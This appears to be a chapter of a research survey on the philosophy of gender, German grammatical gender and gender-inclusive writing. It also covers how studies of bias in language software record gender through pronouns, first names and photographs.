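Some philosophers think that none of these accounts captures what "woman" ordinarily means. Alex Byrne, who also defends the gamete definition of sex, argues in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that they are. He points out that English has words for the adult females of familiar animals, such as "mare" and "doe", and says it would be odd if it had none for humans. He also considers societies in which women hold all the power and men are subordinate. Most speakers would say that women ruled there, but on Haslanger's definition the rulers would not be women, because they would not be subordinate. Kathleen Stock, in *Material Girls* (2021), adds that people need a plain word for the female sex in medicine, sport and crime statistics. Bogardus argues that no definition can include all trans women, because being a woman is different from identifying as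 one.

Byrne's reversal case is a good argument about ordinary English, but it does not refute Haslanger, who says that her definition revises the word for a purpose. Jenkins can reply that "woman" has more than one sense. Trans communities already use it for identity, and their usage is ordinary too. Bogardus's distinction holds for many categories, such as being a doctor, but less clearly for being a punk, which is largely a matter of seeing oneself as one. The dispute is about which of these gender resembles more, so the distinction alone cannot settle it.

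### Three test cases

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, mention men who perform in drag, whom people call "she" on stage and "he" off it. The first case here is one such performer, who thinks of himself as a man. The other two are a trans man whom nobody yet recognises as a man, and a non-binary person who was assigned female at birth and whom colleagues take for a woman.

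| Account | Drag performer | Unrecognised trans man | Non-binary person at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing gender | man, doing femininity on stage | in the category "woman" | in the category "woman" |
| Social position (Haslanger) | man | woman, if subordinate as one | functions as a woman, if subordinate as one |
| Conferral (Ásta) | may be a woman on stage, man off it | woman wherever people see him as one | woman at work |
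| Class and identity (Jenkins) | man in both senses | man by identity, woman by class | non-binary by identity, woman by class |
| Genderqueer (Dembroff) | not genderqueer | not genderqueer | genderqueer, if they resist the division |
| Sex terms (Byrne, Stock) | man | woman | woman |

Butler's theory is missing from the table because it does not assign people to genders. In *Gender Trouble*, Butler uses drag to argue that if a man can produce femininity by imitation, then women's femininity may also be an imitation, with no original.

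The drag performer is the easiest case, because he counts as a man on almost every account. The exception is the conferral account, under which his gender depends on whether the audience goes by his costume or by what it knows about him. His pronoun changes with the setting, but this need not involve any change in his identity.

The case of the trans man divides the accounts more sharply. Haslanger may call him a woman because of how others treat him, and Byrne may do so because of his body. Haslanger's answer could change if strangers began to take him for a man, but Byrne's could not. Only Jenkins's account covers both his understanding of his own gender and how others treat him. Its drawback, as Cosker-Rowland notes, is that he remains a woman in one sense, and people might come to rank those who are men in both senses above him.

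Several accounts classify the non-binary person as a woman at work, which is a fair description of how colleagues treat the person but misrepresents how the person sees themselves.

### When identity depends on context

Researchers sometimes call gender "fluid" or "contextual" without saying what varies. Cao and Daumé note that a person's gender may shift by time or by context, and these are different kinds of change. Write $I(p,t,s)$ for the gender identity of person $p$ in period $t$ and setting $s$. Identity changes over time if, for the same kind of setting,

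$$I(p,t_1,s)\neq I(p,t_2,s)$$

and it changes between settings if, within the same period,

$$I(p,t,s_1)\neq I(p,t,s_2)$$

A person's gender identity can change over years, as when someone identifies as a woman at 20 and as non-binary at 35. A genderfluid person's identity may change within days. But a trans man who comes out at 30 may say that he was always a man, in which case only what others knew about his identity changed.

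A change in a person's gender identity between settings is easy to confuse with a change in how others see them. Cosker-Rowland reports Ásta's example of a computer programmer whose colleagues treat them as a man. People at the bar after work see the programmer as neither a man nor a woman, and at their grandmother's house the family counts them among the women, who have to help. The programmer's perceived gender changes with the setting, but their identity may not. Their identity is contextual in the strict sense only if their own sense of their gender also changes.

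An identity can also depend on culture without ever changing, because one culture may have a gender category with no equivalent in another. Hijras in South Asia have their own communities and a long history, and India's Supreme Court recognised them as a third gender in 2014. A hijra may have the same identity for life and in every setting, but a form that offers only "female", "male" and "non-binary" has no accurate box for it.

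Record keepers can catch changes in a person's social gender over time by asking again later, and changes between settings by asking about particular settings. Neither method helps if the list of answers lacks the person's category.

### Which aspect does discrimination respond to?

An employer who prefers men acts on the gender that an application suggests, without knowing the applicant's gender identity. In the résumé experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, the language models' answers differed between female and male names, although the applicants were fictional and had no gender identity. Cosker-Rowland recounts how the journalist Norah Vincent disguised herself as a man for 18 months, during which others treated her as one, though she never identified as a man. Cosker-Rowland also notes that many non-binary people who were assigned female at birth face discrimination because others take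 them to be women.

Identity can still affect discrimination indirectly. A trans woman's identity may lead her to take oestrogen, which changes her body and so how employers see her. An employer may also reject her because he knows or suspects that she is trans. He is then reacting to her perceived gender, which includes being seen as a man pretending to be a woman, as Jenkins describes. A column with only "female" and "male" cannot record that perception.

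Misgendering, which means referring to or classifying people as a gender that is not theirs, is a different harm from discrimination. If $P$ is the gender that others ascribe to a person and $I$ is the person's identity, discrimination is a difference in how people with different values of $P$ fare, while misgendering is the case $P\neq I$, which nobody can detect from $P$ alone. For example, a company that treats everyone it takes for a woman exactly as well as everyone it takes for a man can still call a trans man "she" in every email. Jenkins regards failure to respect trans people's identities as a serious harm in itself, and links it to other forms of oppression, including violence. Byrne and Stock would dispute that calling a trans man "she" is an error, but it may still distress him. The hiring bias also doesn't depend on who is right in their dispute with Jenkins over the word "woman",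 since an employer can discriminate against people he takes for women either way.

A non-binary person whom colleagues take for a woman belongs in different groups for different studies. Researchers should count them with the women when studying whether the firm underpays people it sees as women, but must record them as non-binary when studying whether its letters and software address staff correctly.

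## Linguistic gender and how German marks it

Languages differ in how much gender their words convey, which affects how a firm can correctly address a non-binary employee. An English letter that begins "Dear Alex" can go on for pages without indicating Alex's gender if the writer avoids "he" and "she". The equivalent German greeting marks gender in its first word, because "dear" is "lieber" before a man's name and "liebe" before a woman's. Some of this marking comes from German grammar and some from the meanings of German words, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of linguistic gender.

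### Grammatical, lexical and referential gender

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. German has three classes: "der Löffel" (the spoon) is masculine, "die Gabel" (the fork) is feminine and "das Messer" (the knife) is neuter. The article changes with the class, even though people don't think of forks as female. In *The feminine anaphoric gender gram, incipient gender marking, maturity*, Wälchli quotes the linguist Charles Hockett's traditional definition of genders as "classes of nouns reflected in the behavior of associated words".

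Lexical gender is part of what a word means, as in "mother", "uncle" or "Mrs". Referential gender is the gender that an expression ascribes to a particular person, as when someone says "she" about a colleague. Cao and Daumé applied these distinctions from sociolinguistics to research on language software, where researchers had tended to lump all "gendered words" together. Of the 27 papers in their sample that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, only three distinguished the two.

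Their example "Every son loves his parents" shows how lexical and referential gender differ. The sentence has no referential gender because it is about sons in general, so there is no particular person whose gender "son" or "his" could indicate. On the usual view, English nouns have no grammatical gender either. Speakers say "his" because being male is part of the meaning of "son".

In German it is harder to see which kind of gender determines a pronoun. "Jeder Sohn liebt seine Eltern" (every son loves his parents) has "seine" (his), but "Sohn" is both masculine in grammar and male in meaning, so the pronoun could depend on either. Nouns that apply to people of any gender show that it follows the grammar. "Jede Person liebt ihre Eltern" (every person loves their parents) has "ihre" (her) because "Person" is a feminine noun, though the sentence is also about men. "Jeder Mensch liebt seine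 Eltern" makes the same claim with "seine" because "Mensch" is masculine.

| Expression | Grammatical gender | Lexical gender | Referential gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "das Mädchen", said of a particular girl | neuter | female | female |
| "die Person", said of a particular man | feminine | none | none |
| "der Mensch", said of a particular woman | masculine | none | none |
| "son" in "every son loves his parents" | none | male | none |

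"Mädchen" (girl) takes the neuter article, but speakers may refer back to the girl as either "es" (it) or "sie" (she), and "sie" becomes more likely the further the pronoun is from the noun. Linguists call nouns that take more than one kind of agreement hybrid nouns. English has a few too. The Surrey Morphology Group's *Grammatical Features Inventory* lists "ship", which some speakers call "she", although nobody says "the ship who sank".

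Toyota (2012), in *Disagreement of feminine gender*, traces neuter words for girls and small children to an ancient way of classifying nouns that depended on the ability to reproduce. A simpler explanation for "Mädchen" (girl) is that all nouns with the diminutive ending "-chen" are neuter, including "Männchen" (little man). In *A Tramp Abroad*, Mark Twain made fun of German genders by translating them literally, so that a fishwife with a fish scale stuck to her was "it" and the scale was "she" (*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, 2020).

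What people know about a person can also override lexical gender. In *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, Ackerman (2019) gives the example "At the farmhouse, the cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen", which sounds wrong, or as if the speaker were misgendering someone on purpose. If the setting is a Halloween party instead, the sentence is fine, because the cowgirl may be a man in costume. Ackerman argues that English speakers match a pronoun mainly to the gender they attribute to the person, which Ackerman calls "conceptual gender", and much less to a formal property of the noun.

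### Is sex part of the definition?

Grammatical gender, as Hockett defines it, need not have anything to do with men and women. Following this definition, Corbett's *Sex-based and Non-sex-based Gender Systems* identifies genders by checking which nouns take the same agreement. Fulfulde, a West African language, has around twenty genders. Its words for "person" and "woman" share one, and its word for "elephant" is in another, with the words for some other large animals and for "field". Corbett calls these classes genders because they work the same way as French and German genders, and points out that "gender" goes back to the Latin "genus", which meant "kind".

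Other linguists use the word "gender" only for systems linked to sex and call the rest "noun classes", so for them Fulfulde has no gender. The choice affects 28 of the 112 languages that Corbett counts as having gender in a worldwide sample. Those 28 classify nouns by some form of animacy, such as whether a noun denotes a human or a living thing, while the other 84 have systems linked to sex.

German has grammatical gender under both the definition based on agreement and the narrower one, which requires a link to sex. The link need only hold for the system as a whole, and in German it does, since most nouns for men are masculine and most nouns for women are feminine. Nouns whose gender can differ from the sex of the person they denote, such as "das Mädchen" (girl), "die Person" (person) and "der Mensch" (human being), therefore don't rule German out. Corbett finds that every gender system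 has some such core of meaning, so those who define gender by agreement can still say that German gender is linked to sex. Their definition seems better for research on bias because it leaves the strength of that link as an empirical question.

English is a harder case for the agreement definition. It has grammatical gender, shown only on pronouns, if "she" agrees with "mother" in the way that a French adjective agrees with its noun, but not if "she" merely refers to the same person. *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (2020), a study of Swedish, cites several linguists, including Corbett, who consider the link between pronoun and noun to be agreement. *Gender, meaning and arbitrariness* also argues that pronouns differ from other agreeing words only in degree. Cao and Daumé treat English as a language without grammatical gender, but note that others dispute this. Wälchli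 avoids the question by defining gender in terms of meaning. He searched translations of the New Testament in 816 languages for grammatical forms that, like "she", refer to a woman the text has already mentioned.

Where grammatical gender seems to follow sex, it often follows social status. Corbett describes southern Polish dialects in which unmarried women of any age are grammatically neuter and refer to themselves with neuter forms. They become grammatically feminine immediately after the church wedding. In Lak, a language of Daghestan, speakers began using a gender that mostly contains animals and things to address young women politely, especially those who earned their own living. The usage spread until it covered every woman outside the speaker's family. Neither change in grammatical gender reflected a change in the women's bodies. McConnell-Ginet, in *Gender and its relation to sex*,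 argues similarly that in English, social gender comes between a person's sex and the choice of pronoun, and calls "natural" gender a myth.

### What readers use to work out a pronoun

A reader who comes across "she" in a text has to decide whom it refers to, and gender can help in several ways. Cao and Daumé tested which cues people rely on. They took passages from the English Wikipedia, each with one pronoun and two names that it might refer to, and paid crowdworkers to choose a name and say how sure they were. They also produced versions of the passages with up to four kinds of cue hidden:

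- "He" and "she" became "they", "xey" or "ze".
- Names became a random initial and surname.
- Nouns with lexical gender became neutral ones, so that "sister" became "sibling".
- Terms of address such as "Mrs" disappeared.

In one passage, Mrs Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt is the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson and worked at the Library of Congress before her brother entered politics. With all the gender cues hidden, she becomes M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider, and "they" worked there before "their" sibling entered politics.

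Neutral pronouns significantly lowered accuracy, and names also affected it. Hiding lexical gender made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that readers ignore lexical gender, because only 49% of the passages contained a noun with lexical gender and only 3% contained a term of address. Hiding the pronoun's gender alone lowered accuracy about as much as hiding all four cues. This makes sense because knowing that Rebekah is a woman does not help a reader resolve "they".

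Cao and Daumé conclude that people rely heavily on gender, especially on social stereotypes, to resolve pronouns. The heavy reliance on gender seems right, but the role of stereotypes is less certain. The cleanest test is to restore "he" and "she" while keeping the other cues hidden, which should help only if people infer gender from stereotypes in the rest of the text, such as a mention of nursing. But some of the improvement could also come from easier reading, since "they" can refer to several people and "xey" was presumably new to many of the crowdworkers.

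Five programs that resolve pronouns showed mostly the same pattern as the crowdworkers but were less accurate. Cao and Daumé also ran them on 95 documents by or about trans and non-binary people, in which 18% of the pronouns were neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "ze"). The programs recognised at least 95% of "he" and "she" as pronouns, about 90% of "they" and 13% of neopronouns. The programs date from 2010 to 2017, so these figures don't describe current language models.

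The experiment was possible because English marks gender in so few words that replacing a pronoun, a name and an occasional noun is enough to hide a person's gender in most sentences. German illustrates why Cao and Daumé say that extending their work to languages with grammatical gender would not be simple.

### How a German sentence agrees

In German the article, the adjective and the pronoun all depend on the gender of the noun, as in these phrases about a new teacher and a new child:

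| | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the new …" | der neue Lehrer | die neue Lehrerin | das neue Kind |
| "a new …" | ein neuer Lehrer | eine neue Lehrerin | ein neues Kind |
| "he, she, it" | er | sie | es |
| "his, her, its" | sein | ihr | sein |
| "the new …" (plural) | die neuen Lehrer | die neuen Lehrerinnen | die neuen Kinder |

In the plural, articles, adjectives and the pronoun "sie" (they) are the same for all three genders. Only the noun still shows a difference, which is why most proposals for gender-inclusive German work better in the plural.

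The gender of German nouns is less arbitrary than it seems to people learning the language. *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a noun's form predicts its gender for about 90% of German nouns of one syllable. *INCLUSIFY* (2022), which presents a benchmark for gender-inclusive German, therefore overstates the case when it calls the gender of nouns in general almost completely arbitrary. For nouns that denote people, meaning usually predicts gender better than form does.

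Following the linguists Hellinger and Bußmann, Müller-Spitzer and colleagues describe three ways in which German nouns indicate a person's gender. Nouns that come from adjectives and verbs show it through the article, so "der Kranke" is a sick man and "die Kranke" a sick woman. Other nouns, such as "Onkel" (uncle) and "Tante" (aunt), or "Feuerwehrmann" and "Feuerwehrfrau" for firefighters, have lexical gender. The most common way is to add "-in" to a masculine noun, which turns "Lehrer" (teacher) into "Lehrerin" and "Arzt" (doctor) into "Ärztin". German very rarely forms a masculine noun from a feminine one, and "Witwer" (widower), from "Witwe" (widow), is one of the few examples.

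A small group of German nouns, including "Person", "Mensch" and "Kind", does not indicate the person's gender. Using them is the easiest way to leave gender unspecified, but few of them are job titles.

### The generic masculine and its rivals

The generic masculine is the use of masculine nouns for people of any or unknown gender. In a headline saying that "die Wissenschaftler" (the scientists) disagree, the word may well include women. But it can also mean men only, as in "drei Wissenschaftler und eine Wissenschaftlerin" (three male scientists and one female one). The two uses look the same, so readers have to tell them apart from context, which software could not yet do reliably when Müller-Spitzer and colleagues wrote.

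Defenders of the generic masculine, such as the linguist Peter Eisenberg, regard it as the neutral form, just as English "day" can mean the opposite of "night" or include it. On this view, "Lehrer" means someone who teaches, and only "Lehrerin" adds a gender. The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle whether readers of "Lehrer" think of women as readily as of men, which experiments can test.

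The alternatives differ in whom they mention:

| Form | "The teachers" | "The teacher" | Whom it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | die Lehrer | der Lehrer | men, or anyone |
| Paired form | die Lehrerinnen und Lehrer | die Lehrerin oder der Lehrer | women and men |
| Noun from a verb | die Lehrenden | der oder die Lehrende | nobody's gender in the plural |
| Gender star | die Lehrer\*innen | der\*die Lehrer\*in | all genders, by intention |

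Paired forms are the oldest and least controversial alternative to the generic masculine, but they refer only to women and men. Nouns such as "Lehrende" (people who teach) are neutral in the plural but need a masculine or feminine article in the singular. The newspaper *Die Zeit* has sometimes used feminine nouns for everyone, a reversal of the generic masculine that remains rare.

The gender star is an asterisk between the masculine part of a noun and the ending "-in" or "-innen". Some writers use a colon or an underscore instead. The star became more widespread as the law changed. The German civil register has offered the entry "divers" since 2018, but *INCLUSIFY* notes that this entry corresponds to none of the three grammatical genders and has no ending of its own.

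The star usually works in the plural, because "Lehrer" and "Lehrerinnen" take the same article and adjective forms. It works less well in the singular, where the writer also has to double the article, as in "der\*die neue Lehrer\*in". For some nouns, removing the star and the ending doesn't leave the correct masculine form. "Ärzt\*innen" (doctors) becomes "Ärzt", but the masculine plural is "Ärzte".

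### What the Council and the governments say

The Council for German Orthography maintains the official spelling rules, which bind schools and public authorities in Germany. In March 2021 it declined to recommend adding the star, the colon or the underscore to those rules, but repeated that people should write to and about everyone with respect.

The revised rules of July 2024 mention the symbols for the first time, but class them as outside the core of German orthography, on the grounds that they are meant to convey something beyond spelling and cause unresolved grammatical problems, such as the double article in "der\*die". The Council said it would continue to observe how people use them. The star is therefore not correct under the official rules, but it isn't exactly a spelling mistake like a missing letter either. Teachers have had to decide how to mark it unless their state decides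 for them.

Saxony barred the symbols from its schools in 2021, and Saxony-Anhalt did so in 2023. Since April 2024 Bavaria has forbidden them in the official writing of its authorities, including schools and universities, and Hesse introduced a similar rule for its administration the same year. In August 2025 Wolfram Weimer, the federal government's commissioner for culture, banned them from his own office's correspondence. None of these rules applies to newspapers, companies or private letters, and officials may still use paired forms and neutral nouns. Meanwhile, many cities, companies and other institutions have issued guidelines in favour of gender-inclusive language.

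The bans therefore affect women and non-binary people differently. A Bavarian official can still mention women explicitly by writing "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer". To include non-binary people, the official has to use a noun that does not mention anyone's gender.

### Why German has no singular "they"

Pronouns are a difficulty as well as nouns, since a text about one non-binary person soon needs a pronoun. English speakers had used "they" for a single unknown person for centuries, as in "somebody left their umbrella", before it became common as a pronoun for non-binary people. German has no equivalent usage. "Jemand" (somebody) is always grammatically masculine, so the German sentence is "Jemand hat seinen Schirm vergessen", with "his".

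Copying the English solution does not work either, because the German word for "they" is "sie", which is also the word for "she". Suppose a writer wants to say of Alex, who is non-binary, "They are tired":

- "Sie ist müde", with a singular verb, means "She is tired".
- "Sie sind müde", with a plural verb, means that several people are tired.
- At the start of a sentence, "Sie sind müde" can also mean "You are tired", because the polite word for "you" is "Sie" with a capital letter.

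Every combination of "sie" and a verb form already has a meaning. With a singular verb it means "she", which is the misgendering the writer hoped to avoid. The possessive has the same problem, since "ihr" means both "her" and "their".

Some German speakers have coined new pronouns. The comics artist Illi Anna Heger created "xier", which combines "sie" and "er". It has a full set of case forms ("xiem" for "him" or "her" after some verbs, "xien" after others) and a matching article, "dier". "En" is part of a broader system proposed by an association for gender-neutral German. The system adds a fourth set of endings for people, so a teacher of any gender is "de Lehrere". Other speakers borrow "they" from English, adapt it to "dey", or ask people to repeat their name instead of using a pronoun. None of these is common in print. Urchs and colleagues found neopronouns in only five of their 1.8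 million newspaper articles.

Swedish shows that a new pronoun can succeed. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) lists Swedish "hen" and English singular "they" among the gender-neutral forms that have become more popular for non-binary people. The change was easier in Swedish than it would be in German, because Swedish masculine and feminine nouns largely merged after the Middle Ages, and its articles and adjectives now distinguish only a common gender from a neuter one. Swedish already used the same article and adjective endings for a teacher of any gender, so it needed only a new pronoun. A German speaker who calls a teacher "xier" still has to choose between "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin", and between "ein neuer" and "eine neue".

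### Whom readers picture

The best-known experiment on the generic masculine, by Gygax and colleagues (2008), compared French, German and English. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as social workers walking through a station, and then a second sentence that mentioned some of the women or some of the men in the group. They had to decide quickly whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. The occupations were typically female, typically male or neutral, and the French and German sentences always named the group in the masculine plural.

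German readers accepted "some of the men" more often than "some of the women", even for occupations in which most people expect women. If the masculine were neutral, they should have accepted the two about equally often, at least for occupations without a gender stereotype. English nouns have no grammatical gender, and English readers followed the stereotypes, accepting women more readily after a typically female occupation and men after a typically male one.

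A defender of the generic masculine can object that the task creates the difficulty. Because "Sozialarbeiter" also has a male-only sense, a reader may briefly settle on that sense before correcting it, without forming a lasting picture of a group of men. The task also draws attention to gender, which a newspaper reader might not think about. This is a fair reason not to read too much into one experiment, but a slower or less certain "yes" to women is still a disadvantage, and researchers have found similar results with other methods. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite the conclusion of Glim and colleagues (2023) that the masculine "does not represent men and women equally well". They add that the size of the effect depends on stereotypes and on the real share of women in an occupation, and that at least part of it comes from the double meaning of the masculine.

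Körner and colleagues (2022) used a similar task and again found that the generic masculine favoured men. With the gender star, readers accepted continuations about women more readily than ones about men, probably because "Lehrer\*innen" looks and sounds much like "Lehrerinnen". Paired forms came closest to balance.

On this evidence, paired forms are the better choice for a writer who wants readers to think of women and men equally. But that was never the star's main purpose, and a task that offers only "the women" and "the men" cannot show whether readers also think of non-binary people. Zacharski and Ferstl (2023) tested this by having people match words with pictures. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues read the result as support for the claim that the symbols cover all gender identities, but one such study is limited evidence.

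### How much text would change

Critics say gender-inclusive German makes texts long, clumsy and hard for learners. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues estimated how much of a text it affects. They randomly sampled German Press Agency reports and articles from three magazines, all from 2006 to 2020. The sample ends in 2020 because the agency announced in 2021 that it would move to gender-neutral language. Annotators went through 261 texts by hand and marked every word that a gender-inclusive version would have to change, including articles and other words that depend on the noun. On average, this was less than 1% of the words. The agency reports in the sample averaged 266 words, so a typical one would need two or three changes.

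This is good evidence against the claim that inclusive German would transform ordinary news writing, but the share of words that would change varies widely between texts. A weather report may mention nobody, while a school's letter to "Schüler" (pupils) and "Lehrer" (teachers) mentions people in nearly every sentence, as do many laws and job advertisements. The share also doesn't measure how distracting each change is, since a single star can annoy a reader who dislikes it. Comprehension studies address that more directly. Those that Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite found that inclusive German texts are no harder to understand, and a French study found that readers slow down at the first inclusive forms and then return to their usual speed.

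### Does grammatical gender shape thought?

The experiments on "Lehrer" and "Sozialarbeiter" are about nouns for people, but a bolder claim is that grammatical gender affects how people think about things that have no sex. The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips made this claim famous in 2003. In English, they asked native speakers of German and Spanish for adjectives to describe objects whose names have opposite genders in the two languages. "Key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. The German speakers suggested words like "hard", "heavy" and "jagged", and the Spanish speakers "golden", "little" and "lovely". For "bridge", which is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, the pattern reversed.

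In a second paper from 2003, Phillips and Boroditsky had German and Spanish speakers rate how similar pictures of objects were to pictures of people. Ratings were higher when the object's grammatical gender matched the person's gender. English speakers showed the same tendency after learning an invented language that put males and females in separate noun classes. This was the strongest part of the case, because the English speakers had not grown up with the other differences between German and Spanish culture.

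The adjective study has not held up well. Boroditsky and her colleagues described it briefly in a book chapter and never published it in full. Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch tried to repeat it in 2014 and did not find the effect. Elpers, Jensen and Holmes (2022) ran a registered replication of the similarity ratings, fixing their methods and analysis in advance, and found little support for the original result.

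Other studies have asked people whether an object in a cartoon should have a man's or a woman's voice. Speakers of French and Spanish tend to choose the voice that matches the noun's grammatical gender. Speakers of German often don't, perhaps because the neuter weakens the link between grammar and sex. But someone who has to give a fork a voice has no other basis for the choice and may simply use the grammar as a hint. Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2019) reviewed 43 studies with 5,895 participants and found that the results depended strongly on the task and the context.

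Large collections of text are another source of evidence. If speakers think of bridges as feminine, they might describe them with different adjectives when they write. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023) finds that a noun's gender is related to the adjectives people use with it, but that the relationship falls to nearly zero once the analysis controls for the noun's meaning. Meaning could explain both the gender and the adjectives. If small, delicate objects happened to be feminine more often in some language, "delicate" would go with feminine nouns there even if grammar had no influence on anyone.

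The claim about keys and bridges is therefore weak, though grammatical gender does seem to matter when things or animals act like people. Ackerman recounts a folk tale in Tsez, a language of the Caucasus that puts all animals in one gender. A rooster married to a hen has an affair with a frog, and listeners take the frog to be female. In a German translation, the affair would seem to be between two males, because "Frosch" is masculine. The linguist Bernard Comrie suggested changing the frog to a toad, "Kröte", which is feminine.

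None of this weakens the evidence on the generic masculine. "Brücke" (bridge) is only grammatically feminine, so an effect on how people imagine bridges would have to come from grammar alone. But "Lehrer" can also mean a male teacher, and German readers regularly see it used in that sense.

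## How studies record gender

Researchers who study bias often cannot ask people their gender, because the data come from old records, published texts or strangers' online profiles. They use a proxy instead, and most proxies depend on assumptions about gender that the researchers may not share.

### The folk model

In 2018 Os Keyes, who studies technology and gender, described the theory of gender behind software that guesses people's gender from their appearance. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) summarise this "folk" model in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (NLP, natural language processing, is software that handles human language). In this model, gender is binary (everyone is a man or a woman), immutable (nobody can change category) and physiological (observers can tell from the body).

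A study can make one of these three assumptions without the others. A survey that offers only "woman" and "man" is binary, but it accepts a trans man's answer that he is a man. Software that labels him from a photograph may rely on all three. Larson also describes a folk view of gender and thinks it can suit a study of how participants see their own gender.

Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in language software to find out how researchers understood gender. They collected 126 in mid-2020, mostly from an existing bibliography, and drew the other 50 at random from papers of 2020 and 2021. Gender had only two values in 118 papers of the first batch (94%) and 41 of the second (82%). In about half of each batch, the researchers never explained what they meant by "gender". In roughly a fifth of the first batch and a third of the second, they acknowledged that gender is not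 binary, but usually in a sentence or footnote that did not affect the method. One team used two values to stay compatible with existing datasets, and wrote that this was not a rejection of non-binary gender.

Part of the improvement may come from collecting the two batches in different ways. Nine of the later papers included more than two genders in their theory, but more than half of these struggled to do so in practice, for example because they had few non-binary participants. The survey's result for both batches together is 159 of 176 papers, or 90%. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) gives it as over 93% of all 176, which is the figure for the earlier batch alone.

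Later surveys show slow change. *Beyond the Binary* reviews 107 conference papers on speech research from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 86% treated gender as binary and 74% did not define it, though definitions became more common towards the end of the period. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 papers about LGBTQIA+ people and language software. They conclude that many works still take a binary view, but they give no percentage to compare with Devinney's, and they deliberately left out papers that applied gender inclusivity only to women and men. Every inclusive paper that specifically studied queerness relied on a list of sexual and gender identities, which allows more than two categories but still fixes them in advance. Hobbs (2025) similarly found that most of 55 papers on bias did not clearly define sexuality.

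Disclaimers remain common in individual papers. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) uses "man" and "woman" and calls this an oversimplification. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, cites "current methodological constraints" and concedes that its approach contributes to excluding non-binary people. Devinney and colleagues had warned that unspecified technical limitations can give the impression that nobody tried. They preferred a paper that explained exactly what went wrong. Its method relied on "she" and "he", could not easily handle singular "they", and found too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". Researchers who write their own test sentences face weaker constraints. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) evaluates language models with gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns as well as "he" and "she".

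Devinney and colleagues also counted what the papers treated as evidence of gender. Some papers used several proxies:

| Proxy | Earlier papers (126) | Later papers (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34 | 18 |
| Lists of gendered words | 31 | 15 |
| Matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" | 26 | 9 |
| First names | 21 | 8 |
| Labels added by annotators | 12 | 6 |
| Profile photographs labelled by people | 3 | 1 |
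| Profile photographs labelled by software | 3 | 0 |

### First names

A name tool starts from a reference list, such as the US Social Security Administration's records of baby names, and calculates what share of the people with each name are women:

$$p(\text{woman}\mid\text{name})=\frac{\text{women with that name}}{\text{everyone with that name}}$$

A name-based gender tool takes a first name, sometimes with a surname or country, and returns "female" or "male" with a confidence score, or no answer. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the tool's list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. A longer list would not help, because the name does not show which Leslies are women.

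Most earlier tests of tools that guess gender from names had compared the tools' guesses with human guesses. Lockhart and colleagues instead surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared the tools' labels with the genders that 19,924 scholars reported. The most popular tool, genderize.io, mislabeled 4.6% of them. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out at roughly 7% against 2%. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men.

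The tool was wrong about every non-binary scholar because it has no label for them. They made up less than 1% of the sample, so a tool can misclassify all of them and still be right about 95% of the time.

The tool misclassified 57% of trans scholars, but 92% of those it misclassified were also non-binary. By the paper's counts, that leaves only four or five errors among fewer than 50 trans women and trans men, or about one in ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that name tools work much better for trans people who are women or men than for those who are non-binary, perhaps because many trans women and men have chosen a name typical of their gender.

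*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 people who finished marathons in 2025. Counting names without an answer as errors, the error rates were 4.8% for NamSor, 8.0% for genderize.io and 8.7% for Gender API. All three did much worse on runners from Asia. The error rate for genderize.io was 2.4% for Europeans and 17.3% for Asians. Some Chinese characters are more common in men's names and others in women's, but different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so the tool cannot tell them apart from that spelling. The sample consisted of the fastest women and men in each race, so the test cannot show how the tools treat non-binary runners.

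Many researchers keep only the labels that the tool is confident about. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's labels with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. Judging by the regional error rates, many of these runners were probably Asian. Devinney and colleagues similarly object that studies using only clearly gendered names skew their results towards the cultural majority.

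Even a good list matching first names to genders can be wrong for the people under study. "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. In the American Sociological Association, one section is 83% women and the mathematical section is 33% women, so a list that fits the whole profession would probably undercount women in the first and overcount them in the second.

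Lockhart and colleagues conclude that tools that infer gender from names measure a culture's consensus about how to gender a name, not a person's gender, so they are better suited to studies of perceived gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) sets out ethical and scientific problems with inferring personal characteristics from names. It has three trans authors whose names such methods would probably fail to interpret.

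### Photographs

Quaresmini and Zanotti describe how software assigns a gender to a face in a photograph. It finds and crops the face, standardizes the size, angle and lighting, and extracts features such as the positions of points around the eyes and jaw. It then sorts the face into one of the classes in its training data, nearly always "female" and "male". Developers usually don't document whether these labels mean sex or gender. Hairstyle seems to affect the result a great deal, even in systems meant to look only at the face, so the software may be picking up gender expression rather than anything about the body.

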